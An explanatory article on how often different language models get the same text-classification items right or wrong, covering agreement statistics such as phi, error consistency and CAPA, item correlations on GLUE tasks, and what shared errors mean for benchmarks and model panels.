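# Correlated correctness and confidence across language models on text classification, and what it means for benchmarks

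## The tasks, the models and the table of results

Language models are programs that learn from large amounts of text. Researchers compare them using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with known answers. In a text classification benchmark, the model picks one label from a short list, such as positive or negative for a film review. The benchmark score is the share of questions a model gets right, but it doesn't show which ones. Models from different companies get many of the same questions right and wrong, and have high or low confidence on many of the same ones. This correlation limits how much we can learn from a benchmark with thousands of questions, or from a vote among a dozen models.

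*Math Natural Language Inference* (de Paiva, Gao and colleagues, 2025) gave five models 279 pairs of sentences about research mathematics and asked whether the first sentence of each pair implies the second. In one pair, the first sentence announces a proof that "magnetic monopoles form an abelian group", and the second repeats it without the word "magnetic". The human label was "neutral", meaning that the second sentence neither follows from the first nor contradicts it, because what holds for magnetic monopoles may fail for monopoles in general. GPT-4, Claude 3, Mistral-large, Llama-2 and Llama-3 all made the same error, answering that the second sentence follows.

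These five models date from 2023 and 2024 and come from four developers. Their accuracy on the 279 pairs ranged from 71% to 91%. All five mislabeled the same eight pairs, and the counts in the paper imply that they chose the same wrong label each time. If their errors had been independent, the expected number of pairs missed by all five, given their error rates, would be about 0.03. Some of the eight are debatable, and the mathematicians disagreed about one of them, so some of the errors may be in the answer key.

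Different language models failed on the same examples even before chatbots. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) trained four models with quite different designs on the same data, then tested them on pairs of sentences with the subject and object swapped. For example, "the senators mentioned the artist" does not imply "the artist mentioned the senators". One model ignored word order, one processed the words in sequence, one used a grammatical parse, and the last was BERT, then among the best available. The parse-based model got 3% of these pairs right, and the other three got 0%.

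### Three kinds of question

Both examples are from natural language inference, the task of classifying whether a premise implies a hypothesis (entailment), rules it out (contradiction) or does neither (neutral). The answer can depend on which sentence is the premise. Someone who has "never seen a hummingbird not flying" may have seen plenty of hummingbirds, so it doesn't follow that they have never seen one. The reverse inference does hold, because someone who has never seen a hummingbird can't have seen one not flying.

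In paraphrase detection, a model decides whether two texts mean the same thing. "How can an adult learn to swim?" and "What is the best way for a grown-up to learn swimming?" would count as a match. In sentiment classification, a model decides whether the tone of a single text is positive or negative. For example, "An hour in, I was checking my watch" would be negative.

Most of the evidence on these tasks comes from GLUE (General Language Understanding Evaluation), a benchmark that Wang, Singh and colleagues (2018) assembled from existing English datasets. Six of its nine tasks are relevant here. The test sizes below, and the best scores as of May 2020, come from *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (Card, Henderson and colleagues, 2020).

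| Dataset | Task | Source of the text | Labels | Test items | Best accuracy, May 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI (Multi-Genre Natural Language Inference) | inference | speech, fiction, government reports and other genres | 3 | 9,796 from genres seen in training; 9,847 from new genres | 91.6%; 91.3% |
| RTE (Recognizing Textual Entailment) | inference | news, Wikipedia | 2 | 3,000 | 91.7% |
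| QNLI (Question-answering NLI) | does this sentence contain the answer to this question? | Wikipedia | 2 | 5,463 | 97.5% |
| QQP (Quora Question Pairs) | paraphrase | questions from the website Quora | 2 | 390,965 | 91.0% |
| MRPC (Microsoft Research Paraphrase Corpus) | paraphrase | online news | 2 | 1,725 | 92.0% |
| SST-2 (Stanford Sentiment Treebank, two-way) | sentiment | film reviews | 2 | 1,821 | 97.2% |

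The labels are not always evenly spread. In MRPC, 68% of the pairs are paraphrases, so a model that always answers "yes" scores about 68%, and two such models would agree on every pair even though neither distinguishes paraphrases from other pairs.

GLUE's organisers keep some of the test labels private, and leaderboard entrants upload their predictions for scoring. Researchers need the labels to see which individual questions a model missed, so they usually use the public validation sets, which hold 9,815 pairs for MNLI and 872 sentences for SST-2.

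### How a model gives a label, and how sure it is

An item is one test example with its reference label, the answer the benchmark treats as right. Correctness is 1 if the model's label matches the reference label and 0 otherwise. Confidence is the probability the model gives to the reference label, whether or not it chose that label. Two families of models produce these numbers in different ways.

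BERT, which Google released in 2018, is an encoder: it turns a text into a list of numbers that represent it. To make a classifier, researchers put a small extra layer on top that outputs one score per label, then train the whole model further on the dataset's own training examples (393,000 of them for MNLI). This extra training is called fine-tuning. A function called softmax converts the scores $z_1, z_2, \dots$ into probabilities that add up to one:

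$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Suppose the scores are 2 for entailment, 1 for neutral and 0 for contradiction. The probabilities are then 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, and the model's label is entailment. If the reference label is neutral, correctness is 0 and confidence is 0.24. In practice, the probabilities are often lopsided. McCoy and colleagues found that their models nearly always assigned more than half of the probability to a single label.

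A generative model such as GPT or Llama has no layer built for the task, so the researcher poses the question in a prompt, perhaps with the options marked A, B and C, and the model predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word). It gives some probability to every token in its vocabulary. Suppose it gives 0.42 to A, 0.14 each to B and C, and the remaining 0.30 to tokens that aren't answer options. A softmax over the logarithms of the three answer probabilities rescales them to add up to one, giving 0.60, 0.20 and 0.20. In *Anchor Points*, Vivek, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2023) computed confidence this way for the generative models in their study of GLUE, and fine-tuned the BERT-type models.

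A model's results depend a good deal on the prompt. In *Lost in Inference*, Madaan, Esiobu and colleagues (2024) tested six Llama and Mistral models that had not yet been trained to follow instructions, comparing the likelihoods each model assigned to the answer letters. On four of five inference benchmarks, the models did poorly when the prompt contained only the question and far better when it also contained one worked example. Each result therefore applies to a model with a particular prompt, and Vivek and colleagues treat each combination as a separate "model".

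Many current closed models, the ones whose developers keep the weights private, return only the label. The calculation above needs the probabilities of the answer tokens, but a user who reaches a model through a chat window, or through a programming interface that returns only text, sees the word "neutral" without its probability. A likely reason for withholding the probabilities is that they make a model easier to copy. Access to them would still not be enough for models that write out their reasoning before answering. The reasoning has usually determined the answer word before the model reaches it, so that word's probability is near 1 even if a second run would have ended on another label. One can ask the same question many times and count the labels, but that multiplies the cost.

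Studies of closed models mostly record correctness, and they have to extract the label from text. The script that de Paiva and colleagues used looked for keywords in the first sentence of each reply and labelled unclear replies as neutral. That default is reasonable for one model, but in a comparison of several models it risks counting two garbled replies as agreement.

### Reading the table in two directions

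A response table shows the results for several models on several items, with one row per model and one column per item. The table below uses invented data. Every item has two possible labels, so a model is correct exactly when its confidence exceeds 0.5. Each cell gives correctness, then confidence in brackets.

| Model | Item 1 | Item 2 | Item 3 | Item 4 | Item 5 | Item 6 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
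| A | 1 (0.99) | 1 (0.98) | 0 (0.05) | 1 (0.90) | 1 (0.85) | 1 (0.70) | 5 of 6 |
| B | 1 (0.95) | 1 (0.93) | 0 (0.10) | 1 (0.80) | 1 (0.75) | 0 (0.40) | 4 of 6 |
| C | 1 (0.80) | 1 (0.78) | 0 (0.25) | 0 (0.30) | 0 (0.35) | 1 (0.60) | 3 of 6 |
| D | 1 (0.70) | 1 (0.66) | 0 (0.35) | 0 (0.20) | 0 (0.25) | 0 (0.30) | 2 of 6 |

The item correlation between two columns measures whether the models that do well on one item also do well on the other. Items 4 and 5 have the same pattern of right and wrong answers, so their correlation is 1, and only one of the two is needed to rank these four models by correctness. Items 4 and 6 have a correlation of 0, and item 6 separates A from B and C from D, which item 4 cannot do.

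Every model gets the same result on items 1, 2 and 3, so correctness on these items can't be correlated with anything. Confidence can, because it still varies between models. All four models are right on items 1 and 2, but A is more confident than D on both, and the confidences on the two items correlate at above 0.99. On item 3 the order reverses, and better models give less probability to the reference label. In real data, a column like that would be a reason to suspect the label.

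Comparing two rows shows how strongly two models' errors are correlated, that is, whether they tend to fail on the same items. A standard measure is the phi coefficient, which is the ordinary correlation applied to two lists of zeros and ones. It is 0.71 for C and D, and 0 for B and C. B and C both fail item 3, but B fails a third of the six items and C fails half, so they would share one failure on average even if their errors were independent.

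The correlations between items and the error correlations between models come from the same grid, but either can change without the other. Deleting items 1 to 3 leaves the correlations among items 4, 5 and 6 unchanged, but lowers the error correlation between B and C from 0 to −1, because B then fails only item 6 and C fails only items 4 and 5. On each of the deleted items, the models all succeeded or all failed, which had hidden how differently B and C behave on the rest. Restoring those items and deleting model D instead leaves the error correlations among A, B and C unchanged, but lowers the correlation between items 4 and 6 from 0 to −0.5.

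An item correlation therefore depends on which models are in the table, and an error correlation depends on which items are in it. Item correlations compare columns and are useful for shortening a benchmark, because they help estimate how many different questions it contains. When several models vote on an answer, error correlations are more useful, since comparing rows helps estimate how many distinct sets of answers the models give.

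### GLUE in 2026

GLUE is no longer useful for comparing leading models. The scores in the dataset table were already above 90% in May 2020, when Card and colleagues warned that MRPC and SST-2 had become too small to measure further progress. A model with 97.2% accuracy on SST-2 misses about 51 of the 1,821 test sentences. In a response table of models this accurate, most columns will look like items 1 and 2 above, so any estimate of shared errors rests on a few dozen sentences.

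Madaan and colleagues observed in late 2024 that only one release paper for a large language model, GPT-3's, had reported results on an inference benchmark. They thought developers had dropped these benchmarks too early, since most of the inference datasets they tried, including MNLI, still separated small models from large ones. They also read 40 MNLI items that the largest Llama 3.1 model was marked wrong on and found some ambiguity in every one. To check the original labels on a larger scale, they used ChaosNLI, which has 100 new human labels per item for part of MNLI and two similar datasets. On the MNLI part, which is harder than MNLI as a whole, the majority label differed from the original on 32% of items, which limits how well scores against the original labels measure correctness.

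In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) call a benchmark saturated when the top models' scores are too close to tell apart statistically and near the highest level that seems reachable. They examined 60 language benchmarks, including GLUE, and rated 29 as highly or very highly saturated. The share was 43% for benchmarks less than two years old and 55% for those older than five years, such as GLUE, but the trend with age was not statistically significant.

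Researchers still use the data, though no longer the leaderboard. Inference and sentiment items take little compute and have few possible answers, so they suit item-by-item comparisons of many models. Classifying them also resembles the work of a judge, a model that grades text, often the output of other models. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, used inference items to test whether a panel of judges is more reliable than a single one, and cites a 2024 study of much the same question for sentiment classifiers.

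Kohli took 1,000 MNLI items from ChaosNLI, split equally among items with low, medium and high human disagreement, and counted the majority of each item's 100 human labels as correct. Nine models from seven developers, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, had to answer with a single word, so the response table records whether each answer was correct but not how confident the model was. Accuracy ranged from 64% to 72%, which is low by GLUE's standards because so many of the items are contentious. If the models were independent, the product of their accuracies implies that all nine would be right on about 29 items, but they were all right on 290. They were all wrong on 51, where independence predicts fewer than one.

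## How similarity between two models is measured

Two accurate models agree on most items simply because both are usually right. Suppose each gets 90% of items right and their errors are independent, meaning that a list of one model's misses would be no help in predicting the other's. Both will be right on 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of items and both wrong on 0.1 × 0.1 = 1%, so their results match on 82%. For two independent models at 50% accuracy, the figure is 25% + 25% = 50%. With accuracies $a_1$ and $a_2$, chance agreement is

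$$c_{\text{exp}} = a_1 a_2 + (1-a_1)(1-a_2)$$

This formula counts two models as agreeing when both are right or both are wrong. They may choose the same label less often, because two wrong models can pick different wrong labels. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) therefore counts only the items that both models get right, and gives 81% and 25% as the least agreement to expect from independent models at these accuracies.

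A single example can serve for all the measures. Two models, A and B, answer 1,000 items, and each misses 100. If their errors were independent, they would share about 10 misses. Suppose they share 60:

| | B right | B wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A right | 860 | 40 |
| A wrong | 40 | 60 |

### Measures based on right and wrong

Raw agreement is the share of items on which both models are right or both are wrong, here 0.92. In principle it runs from 0 to 1, but the models' accuracies, $a_1$ and $a_2$, narrow that range. *The Illusion of Equivalency* (2026), a study of how storing weights at lower precision changes models, proves that the share of items both models get right lies between $\max(0, a_1+a_2-1)$ and $\min(a_1, a_2)$. For two models at 90% accuracy, that share is between 0.8 and 0.9, which puts raw agreement between 0.8 and 1. Two such models would agree on 82% of items by chance, so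 an agreement of 85% is only three points above chance.

The phi coefficient removes the chance part by looking at shared misses. Write $e_1$ and $e_2$ for the two error rates and $w$ for the share of items that both models miss:

$$\phi = \frac{w - e_1 e_2}{\sqrt{e_1(1-e_1)\,e_2(1-e_2)}}$$

The numerator is the rate of shared misses minus the rate expected if errors were independent, 0.06 − 0.01 = 0.05. The denominator is 0.09, so phi is 0.56. Phi is 0 when errors are independent, 1 when the models miss exactly the same items, and negative when they share fewer misses than expected under independence.

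Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, proposed error consistency as a way to compare image classifiers with people. It takes the agreement observed beyond chance and divides it by the most that was possible:

$$\kappa = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}} = \frac{0.92 - 0.82}{1 - 0.82} = 0.56$$

The match with phi is no accident. With a little algebra, error consistency becomes

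$$\kappa = \frac{w - e_1 e_2}{\tfrac{1}{2}\left[e_1(1-e_2) + e_2(1-e_1)\right]}$$

which has the same numerator as phi. The denominator here is the ordinary average of $e_1(1-e_2)$ and $e_2(1-e_1)$, and phi's is their geometric mean. The two averages coincide when the models are equally accurate. Otherwise the geometric mean is smaller, so phi lies a bit further from zero. Models C and D in the invented response table of the previous section, with scores of 3 and 2 out of 6, have a phi of 0.71 and an error consistency of 0.67.

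Researchers disagree about whether to use kappa or phi. Geirhos and colleagues left out ordinary correlation, citing work that finds it unsuitable as a measure of agreement. Kohli chose phi, which is an ordinary correlation, because the formula for the effective number of votes in a panel needs one, and because kappa mixes how common errors are with how dependent they are. I don't think the choice matters much for models of similar accuracy.

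 At the error rates of Kohli's panel, the two measures differ by less than 2%.

Unequal accuracy matters more, because it caps both measures. If one model is 90% accurate and the other 70%, the weaker one must miss at least 200 of 1,000 items that the stronger one gets right. Even if it also misses everything the stronger one misses, phi can't exceed 0.51 and error consistency can't exceed 0.41. Both measures also have a lower limit, which is −0.11 for two models at 90%. If their errors were independent, they would both miss only about 10 of 1,000 items, so even having no errors in common is only slightly below chance.

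Klein, Meven and colleagues (2025) showed in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* that error consistency is undefined if both models are perfect and 0 if only one is, whatever the other's accuracy. They also found that, for models of equal accuracy, error consistency equals the share of results that one model would have to copy from the other, with the rest independent. In the example, B copies 556 of A's results, including about 56 misses. Among the other 444 items, about four more shared misses occur by chance, for a total of 60.

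Klein and colleagues estimate the precision of a value with the bootstrap, which here means drawing 1,000 items at random from the example's 1,000, allowing repeats, recomputing the measure, and repeating this many times to see how much the value varies. They advise using at least 1,000 items and models with accuracy near 75%, and no higher than 90%. The example only just meets that advice, and a standard large-sample formula still gives a 95% interval of roughly 0.47 to 0.64. On the 872 validation sentences of SST-2, two models at 97% accuracy each misclassify about 26 sentences, and one more shared error raises error consistency by 0.04.

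Neither measure distinguishes errors that two models share because they are similar from errors they share because some items are hard for everyone. Suppose 833 of the 1,000 items are so easy that A and B always get them right. On the other 167, each model is wrong 60% of the time, independently of the other. Each then misses about 100 items and they share about 60, as in the example. Phi is therefore 0.56, even though one model's errors don't help predict the other's once we know which items are hard. For this reason, Geirhos and colleagues treat similar errors as necessary but not sufficient evidence of a similar strategy. Separating the two explanations requires outside information about difficulty, such as the human disagreement that Kohli used to group items.

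### Measures based on the wrong label

In a two-label task, two models that both get an item wrong must have given the same answer. The reference label and whether a model was correct are therefore enough to determine which label it chose. Of the six GLUE datasets described earlier, only MNLI has a third label, so it is the only one where two models can get the same item wrong in different ways. For example, if the reference label is "entailment", one model might answer "neutral" and the other "contradiction".

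Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured the share of items missed by both models on which the two give the same wrong answer. Easy items that both models get right can't inflate this measure. If wrong answers are spread evenly over the wrong options, the chance level on a task with $k$ options is $1/(k-1)$, which is one half for MNLI and one third for four-option questions. On a two-label task the measure is always 1 and therefore useless. It also doesn't capture how often both models miss the same item, so a pair with two shared misses can score the same as a pair with 200.

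Models rarely spread their errors evenly across the wrong labels, though. Suppose that when the reference label is "entailment", each model's errors are "neutral" 80% of the time and "contradiction" 20%. Two independent models will then give the same answer on 0.64 + 0.04 = 68% of the examples both get wrong, compared with 50% if their errors were spread evenly. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that some wrong answers are closer to correct than others and that their measure treats them all alike.

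*Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) reports that, across 38 models and eight multiple-choice benchmarks, wrong answers from different models coincided up to 3.2 times as often as they would if spread evenly over the incorrect options. (With three labels the factor can't exceed 2, because evenly spread wrong answers would already coincide half the time.) For each pair of models, Tieman and Markou therefore estimate the chance level from the wrong answers that the other 36 models give to the same questions. This works well for finding unusually similar pairs, but it subtracts too much when judging how independent models are in general, because a wrong answer that every model tends to choose is part of the dependence.

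Tieman and Markou also use a single measure that combines failing together with giving the same wrong answer. It is the share of items missed by at least one model (140 in the example) on which both models give the same wrong label. This share equals the fraction of these items that both models miss (60 of 140, or 0.43) multiplied by the fraction of jointly missed items on which their labels match. A low value can therefore occur because the models rarely miss the same items or because they give different wrong labels when they do.

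### Chance-adjusted probabilistic agreement

Goel and colleagues designed chance-adjusted probabilistic agreement (CAPA) to take account of the wrong label and the probabilities together. It has the same form as error consistency, with both terms redefined. For $n$ items and $k$ labels, observed agreement is

$$c^p_{\text{obs}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{x}\sum_{j=1}^{k} p_1(j \mid x)\, p_2(j \mid x)$$

where $p_1(j \mid x)$ is the probability the first model gives to label $j$ on item $x$. Multiplying the two models' probabilities for a label gives the chance that both would produce it if each drew its answer at random from its own probabilities. Adding over the labels gives the chance that the two draws match, and the outer sum averages this over items.

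Expected agreement needs only each model's average confidence in the reference label, $\bar p_1$ and $\bar p_2$:

$$c^p_{\text{exp}} = \bar p_1 \bar p_2 + \frac{(1-\bar p_1)(1-\bar p_2)}{k-1}$$

The first term is the chance that two independent models both draw the reference label. In the second, $(1-\bar p_1)(1-\bar p_2)$ is the chance that both draw a wrong one, and dividing by $k-1$ gives the chance that the wrong labels match, assuming an even spread. CAPA is then

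$$\kappa_p = \frac{c^p_{\text{obs}} - c^p_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c^p_{\text{exp}}}$$

Goel and colleagues give an example with two items and two labels. The first model gives the first label probabilities of 0.9 and 0.8 on the two items, and the second model gives it 0.7 and 0.6. That label is correct for the first item and wrong for the second. Both models therefore get the first item right and the second wrong, so their error consistency is 1. If each model's label is drawn at random from its probabilities, the two labels match with probability 0.66 on the first item and 0.56 on the second. The average, 0.61, is the observed agreement. Each model gives the correct label an average probability of 0.55, so expected agreement is about 0.51 and CAPA is 0.21.

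CAPA lies between −1 and 1, but it approaches 1 only when both models are nearly certain of their answers. For example, a model that gives the right label a probability of 0.8 on every item of a two-label task scores 0 against an exact copy of itself, because observed and expected agreement are both 0.68. A low CAPA can therefore mean that the models are unsure or that they differ.

When probabilities are unavailable, Goel and colleagues assign a probability of 1 to the chosen label and 0 to the rest, so we can compare all the measures on the 1,000-item example. The table assumes three labels and splits the 60 items both models get wrong in different ways.

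| Measure | 60 same label | 30 same, 30 different | 60 different |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw agreement on right and wrong | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Phi and error consistency | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| Raw agreement on the label | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.86 |
| Agreement when both err | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.00 |
| Same wrong label, when at least one errs | 0.43 | 0.21 | 0.00 |
| CAPA, from labels alone | 0.57 | 0.41 | 0.24 |

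CAPA stays above zero in the last column because both models are right on 860 items, while 810 would be expected if their errors were independent. On a two-label task, only the first column is possible. Chance agreement then rises from 0.815 to 0.82, and CAPA equals error consistency at 0.56.

The choice between the more elaborate measures seems to matter little for ranking pairs of models by similarity. Tieman and Markou had each model answer every item five times and compared all 25 pairings of two models' answers to approximate the probabilities that are unavailable for closed models. CAPA and their own chance-corrected measure ranked the model pairs almost identically, with rank correlations of 0.93 to 1.00 across the eight benchmarks. But CAPA's values were higher because of its even-spread assumption, so a CAPA above zero is weaker evidence of dependence than it looks.

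Papers also use "kappa" for Cohen's original statistic, which compares the two models' predicted labels and ignores the reference labels. *What if I ask in alia lingua?* (2025), a study of how consistently a model answers across languages, has an example with six items and three labels. Two sets of predictions are right on the first five items and wrong in different ways on the sixth. Cohen's kappa of the predicted labels is 0.71, error consistency is 1, and CAPA is 0.43.

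These versions of kappa also define chance agreement differently. The two models from the previous section that answer "yes" to every MRPC pair miss the same items, so their error consistency is 1, whereas Cohen's kappa treats all of their agreement as chance. A high error consistency on a dataset with uneven labels may therefore reflect a shared preference for one label.

### Agreement in confidence

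Comparing only the labels that two models choose can misrepresent how similar the models are. Goel and colleagues describe two models that give nearly the same probabilities to two labels, 0.49 and 0.51 for one model and 0.51 and 0.49 for the other, but choose different labels. Another two models, at 0.99 and 0.01 and at 0.51 and 0.49, choose the same label with very different confidence. CAPA's observed agreement is 0.50 for the first pair and 0.51 for the second, so it doesn't distinguish the two pairs.

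A more direct approach is to correlate two models' confidence in the reference label across items. Probabilities near 0 and 1 complicate this, because they have almost no room left to move. A rise from 0.98 to 0.99 halves the probability of a wrong answer, but on the probability scale it is no bigger than a rise from 0.50 to 0.51. The logit transform stretches the ends of the scale:

$$\text{logit}(p) = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

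It turns 0.5 into 0, 0.9 into 2.2, 0.99 into 4.6 and 0.01 into −4.6. Vivek and colleagues applied it before correlating pairs of items across models, on the grounds that quantities confined between 0 and 1 can follow a straight line only over a limited range. The same reasoning holds for pairs of models, as in this invented two-label example:

| | Item 1 | Item 2 | Item 3 | Item 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
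| First model, logit | −3 | −1 | 1 | 3 |
| Second model, logit | −1 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| First model, confidence | 0.05 | 0.27 | 0.73 | 0.95 |
| Second model, confidence | 0.27 | 0.73 | 0.95 | 0.99 |

The second model's logit is always 2 higher than the first's, so the logits correlate perfectly. The probabilities correlate at only 0.92, because the second model's confidence flattens out near 1. However, using logits can let a few extreme items dominate the correlation. A rise in probability from 0.999 to 0.999999 doubles the logit from 6.9 to 13.8, though a user would notice no difference, and probabilities of exactly 0 or 1 have infinite logits unless the researcher caps them.

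The two models in the table rank the items identically by difficulty, but they label item 2 differently, and their error consistency is only 0.5. Tetrachoric correlation suits this situation. It assumes that each yes-or-no result depends on whether a hidden, normally distributed quantity is above a cutoff, and it estimates the correlation between the two models' hidden quantities. Two models that share a scale of difficulty but have different cutoffs can therefore have a high tetrachoric correlation.

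Moran and Whiting (2026), in *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition*, used this statistic to study stated confidence, which is what a model reports about itself and may differ from the probability it gives to a label. They asked 20 models, including ones from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek, whether they could answer each question in six benchmarks, and recorded a yes or no. One benchmark was SQuAD, whose questions about Wikipedia passages were asked without the passages. A single scale shared by all the models accounted for about 55% of the variation in their confidence on SQuAD, and another for about 68% of the variation in their performance. The pattern was weaker on MMLU-Pro, which covers many academic subjects, and on legal questions. The results clearly violated the statistic's assumptions on two of the three mathematics and coding benchmarks, and Moran and Whiting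 treat their findings for all three as exploratory.

The models' confidence was also partly interchangeable. On SQuAD, the pooled answers of all the models were a better predictor of which questions Claude 3 Haiku would get right than 20 answers per question from Haiku itself. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the pooled answers scored 0.75 and Haiku's own scored 0.62.

However, shared confidence was a poor predictor of shared success. Across all SQuAD questions, the confidence scale and the performance scale correlated at 0.59. The correlation fell to 0.23 among questions where 10% to 90% of the models were right and 10% to 90% predicted they could answer. Moran and Whiting suggest that the models were reacting to surface features such as a question's length and vocabulary. None of the six benchmarks is a standard inference, paraphrase or sentiment dataset, so these results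 don't show whether confidence predicts correctness equally poorly on those datasets.

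## Items that rise and fall together across models

Vivek and colleagues calculated item correlations for six GLUE tasks and found that, for many pairs of items, models with more confidence on one also had more confidence on the other. They took this to suggest that modern benchmarks contain many redundant examples. But much of the pattern would also appear if some models were better than others, or if weak models leaned towards one label whatever the text, so the correlations don't show that models process the two items in the same way.

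### Eighty-seven rows on six tasks

Vivek and colleagues (final version March 2024) report using 48 models in four groups: 27 BERT-type models, fine-tuned separately for each task; 11 small GPT-type models not trained to follow instructions, such as GPT-2; five models with that training, such as Falcon-7B-Instruct; and five from OpenAI's GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 series. Each BERT-type model has one row in the table. Each generative model has three, because it answered three differently worded prompts per task, without worked examples. The appendix lists only ten GPT-type models, which matches the table's 27 + 30 + 15 + 15 = 87 rows. The columns are validation items, from 277 for RTE to 6,000 each for QQP and MNLI.

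The models vary widely in quality, partly because Vivek and colleagues trained all the BERT-type models with the same settings instead of finding the best settings for each. They did this to test their method over a wide range of performance. On SST-2, these models' accuracies range from 51% to 95%.

Each of the 87 rows gives a confidence in each item's reference label. The item correlation between two items is the Pearson correlation of these confidences across the rows, after converting them to logits. The 872 sentences of SST-2 form 379,756 pairs. For data without reference labels, the proposed method is to correlate the models' probabilities for each label in turn and average the results.

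In one example from QQP, the points from all four groups follow a rising line, so a model that is right about one pair of questions is usually right about the other pair. When the correlation was high, the slope tended to be near one and the intercept near zero, so each model was about equally confident on both items. The same was true with ten models instead of 87, so Vivek and colleagues doubt that many of the high correlations are due to chance. They show the correlations as heat maps of 50 items per task and give no average, so it is hard to say how common the strong ones are.

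### How many patterns the table contains

If many columns resemble each other, a short description can replace the whole table. Suppose each item has a number for how easy it is, each model has a number for how good it is, and multiplying the two gives roughly the right confidence in every cell. The table then contains one underlying pattern, and its approximate rank is 1. If getting close takes a second pattern, with its own numbers for the items and the models, the rank is 2, and so on. In symbols, a table of approximate rank $R$ satisfies

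$$p_{mi} \approx \sum_{r=1}^{R} u_{mr}\, v_{ri}$$

where $p_{mi}$ is model $m$'s confidence on item $i$, $v_{ri}$ is the item's value in pattern $r$, and $u_{mr}$ is the weight of that pattern for the model. The SST-2 table has 87 × 872 = 75,864 cells. Two patterns, which take 1,918 numbers to write down, reproduce it with an average error of 0.09.

The table below gives the ranks that Vivek and colleagues found, with the average error in brackets.

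| Models | MNLI | SST-2 | QQP | RTE | MRPC | QNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-type (27 rows) | 2 (0.1) | 1 (0.08) | 2 (0.06) | 2 (0.07) | 2 (0.08) | 1 (0.08) |
| GPT-type (30 rows) | 1 (0.07) | 2 (0.05) | 2 (0.06) | 2 (0.06) | 4 (0.1) | 2 (0.08) |
| Instruction-tuned (15 rows) | 3 (0.07) | 2 (0.09) | 2 (0.1) | 2 (0.08) | 3 (0.09) | 3 (0.09) |
| OpenAI (15 rows) | 4 (0.1) | 3 (0.1) | 4 (0.09) | 3 (0.1) | 7 (0.1) | 7 (0.09) |
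| All (87 rows) | 3 (0.09) | 2 (0.09) | 3 (0.09) | 2 (0.08) | 7 (0.1) | 3 (0.09) |

Most of these ranks are far below the maximum possible, which is the number of rows. The result is weaker for the OpenAI group. On MRPC and QNLI, describing its 15 rows takes seven patterns, and those rows come from only five models.

On every task except MRPC, the pooled table has a lower rank than the OpenAI rows alone. This can happen because an average error over 87 rows can be small even when the fit to 15 of them is poor. The pooled ranks may therefore understate how varied the OpenAI models are, and they may not hold for today's models.

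An average error of 0.1 is also hard to judge without knowing how much the confidences vary. If every model gave every reference label a probability between 0.4 and 0.6, a table with 0.5 in every cell would have rank 1 and an error of at most 0.1, but it would show only that the models were unsure. The GPT-type models' rank of 1 on MNLI may be a case of this, since models without instruction training tend to do poorly on inference when the prompt has no worked example.

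### What carries over between model families

Vivek and colleagues also tested whether a trend in one group of models holds in another. From each task they drew 1,000 pairs of items that correlated above 0.8 in one group. They fitted a line to that group's confidences on each pair, then used it to predict another group's confidence on one item from its confidence on the other. The errors were mostly low, and lowest when the lines were fitted to all the groups together. Lines fitted to the BERT-type models predicted the generative models' confidences poorly.

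Individual models can also deviate from the trends. When Vivek and colleagues used other models' trends to predict how OpenAI's text-curie-001 would answer QQP with one of the prompts, the predictions matched its answers only 54% of the time.

Negative trends, where more confidence on one item goes with less on the other, carried over less well than positive ones. Vivek and colleagues suspect that negative trends occur because some models can't get both items right, and that stronger models don't have this weakness.

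One sentence in the SST-2 sample correlated negatively with nearly all the others. The reviewer roots for two characters and even likes them, "though perhaps it's an emotion closer to pity". The reference label is positive, which a reader could easily dispute. Prompted models that were more confident in the reference label on other sentences tended to be less confident in it here. The fine-tuned models showed no trend either way, probably because they had learned some of the dataset's conventions from thousands of SST-2 labels, while the prompted models relied on the meaning of "positive" they had learned elsewhere.

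### Ability and difficulty

Examiners have long worked with the same kind of table, with pupils as rows and questions as columns. Their standard tool is item response theory, which explains each right or wrong answer by the ability of the person answering and the properties of the question. Rodriguez, Barrow and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluation Examples Are Not Equally Informative*, applied it to language models. The simplest version fits on one line:

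$$\text{logit}(p_{mi}) = \theta_m - \beta_i$$

Here $p_{mi}$ is the probability that model $m$ gets item $i$ right, $\theta_m$ is the model's ability and $\beta_i$ is the item's difficulty. A model with an ability of 2 has an 88% chance of getting an item of difficulty 0 right and a 27% chance for an item of difficulty 3. Fuller versions multiply the difference between ability and difficulty by the item's discrimination, which measures how sharply the item separates strong models from weak ones. They may also add a floor for lucky guesses or a ceiling for items that almost every model misses.

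Lalor, Wu and Yu (2016), in *Building an Evaluation Scale using Item Response Theory*, were the first to use the theory on one of these tasks. They fitted it to human answers on textual entailment, then placed language systems on the resulting scale. A system with high accuracy didn't always get a high ability estimate, because the estimate also depends on which items it gets right.

In *Comparing Test Sets with Item Response Theory*, Vania, Htut and colleagues (2021) used 18 models, including BERT and its relatives, in place of human test-takers. They saved each model at five stages of fine-tuning, which gave 90 sets of answers on 29 datasets. MNLI and SNLI, an older inference dataset, had few items that could still separate the best models. On 4% of the items across the datasets, all 90 sets were right or all 90 were wrong.

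If confidence followed the one-line equation, the logits for any two items would differ by the same amount in every model. The correlation between any two items across models would then be exactly 1, with a slope of 1, much like the strong trends in GLUE. So a single scale of ability could produce strong correlations among items that have nothing else in common.

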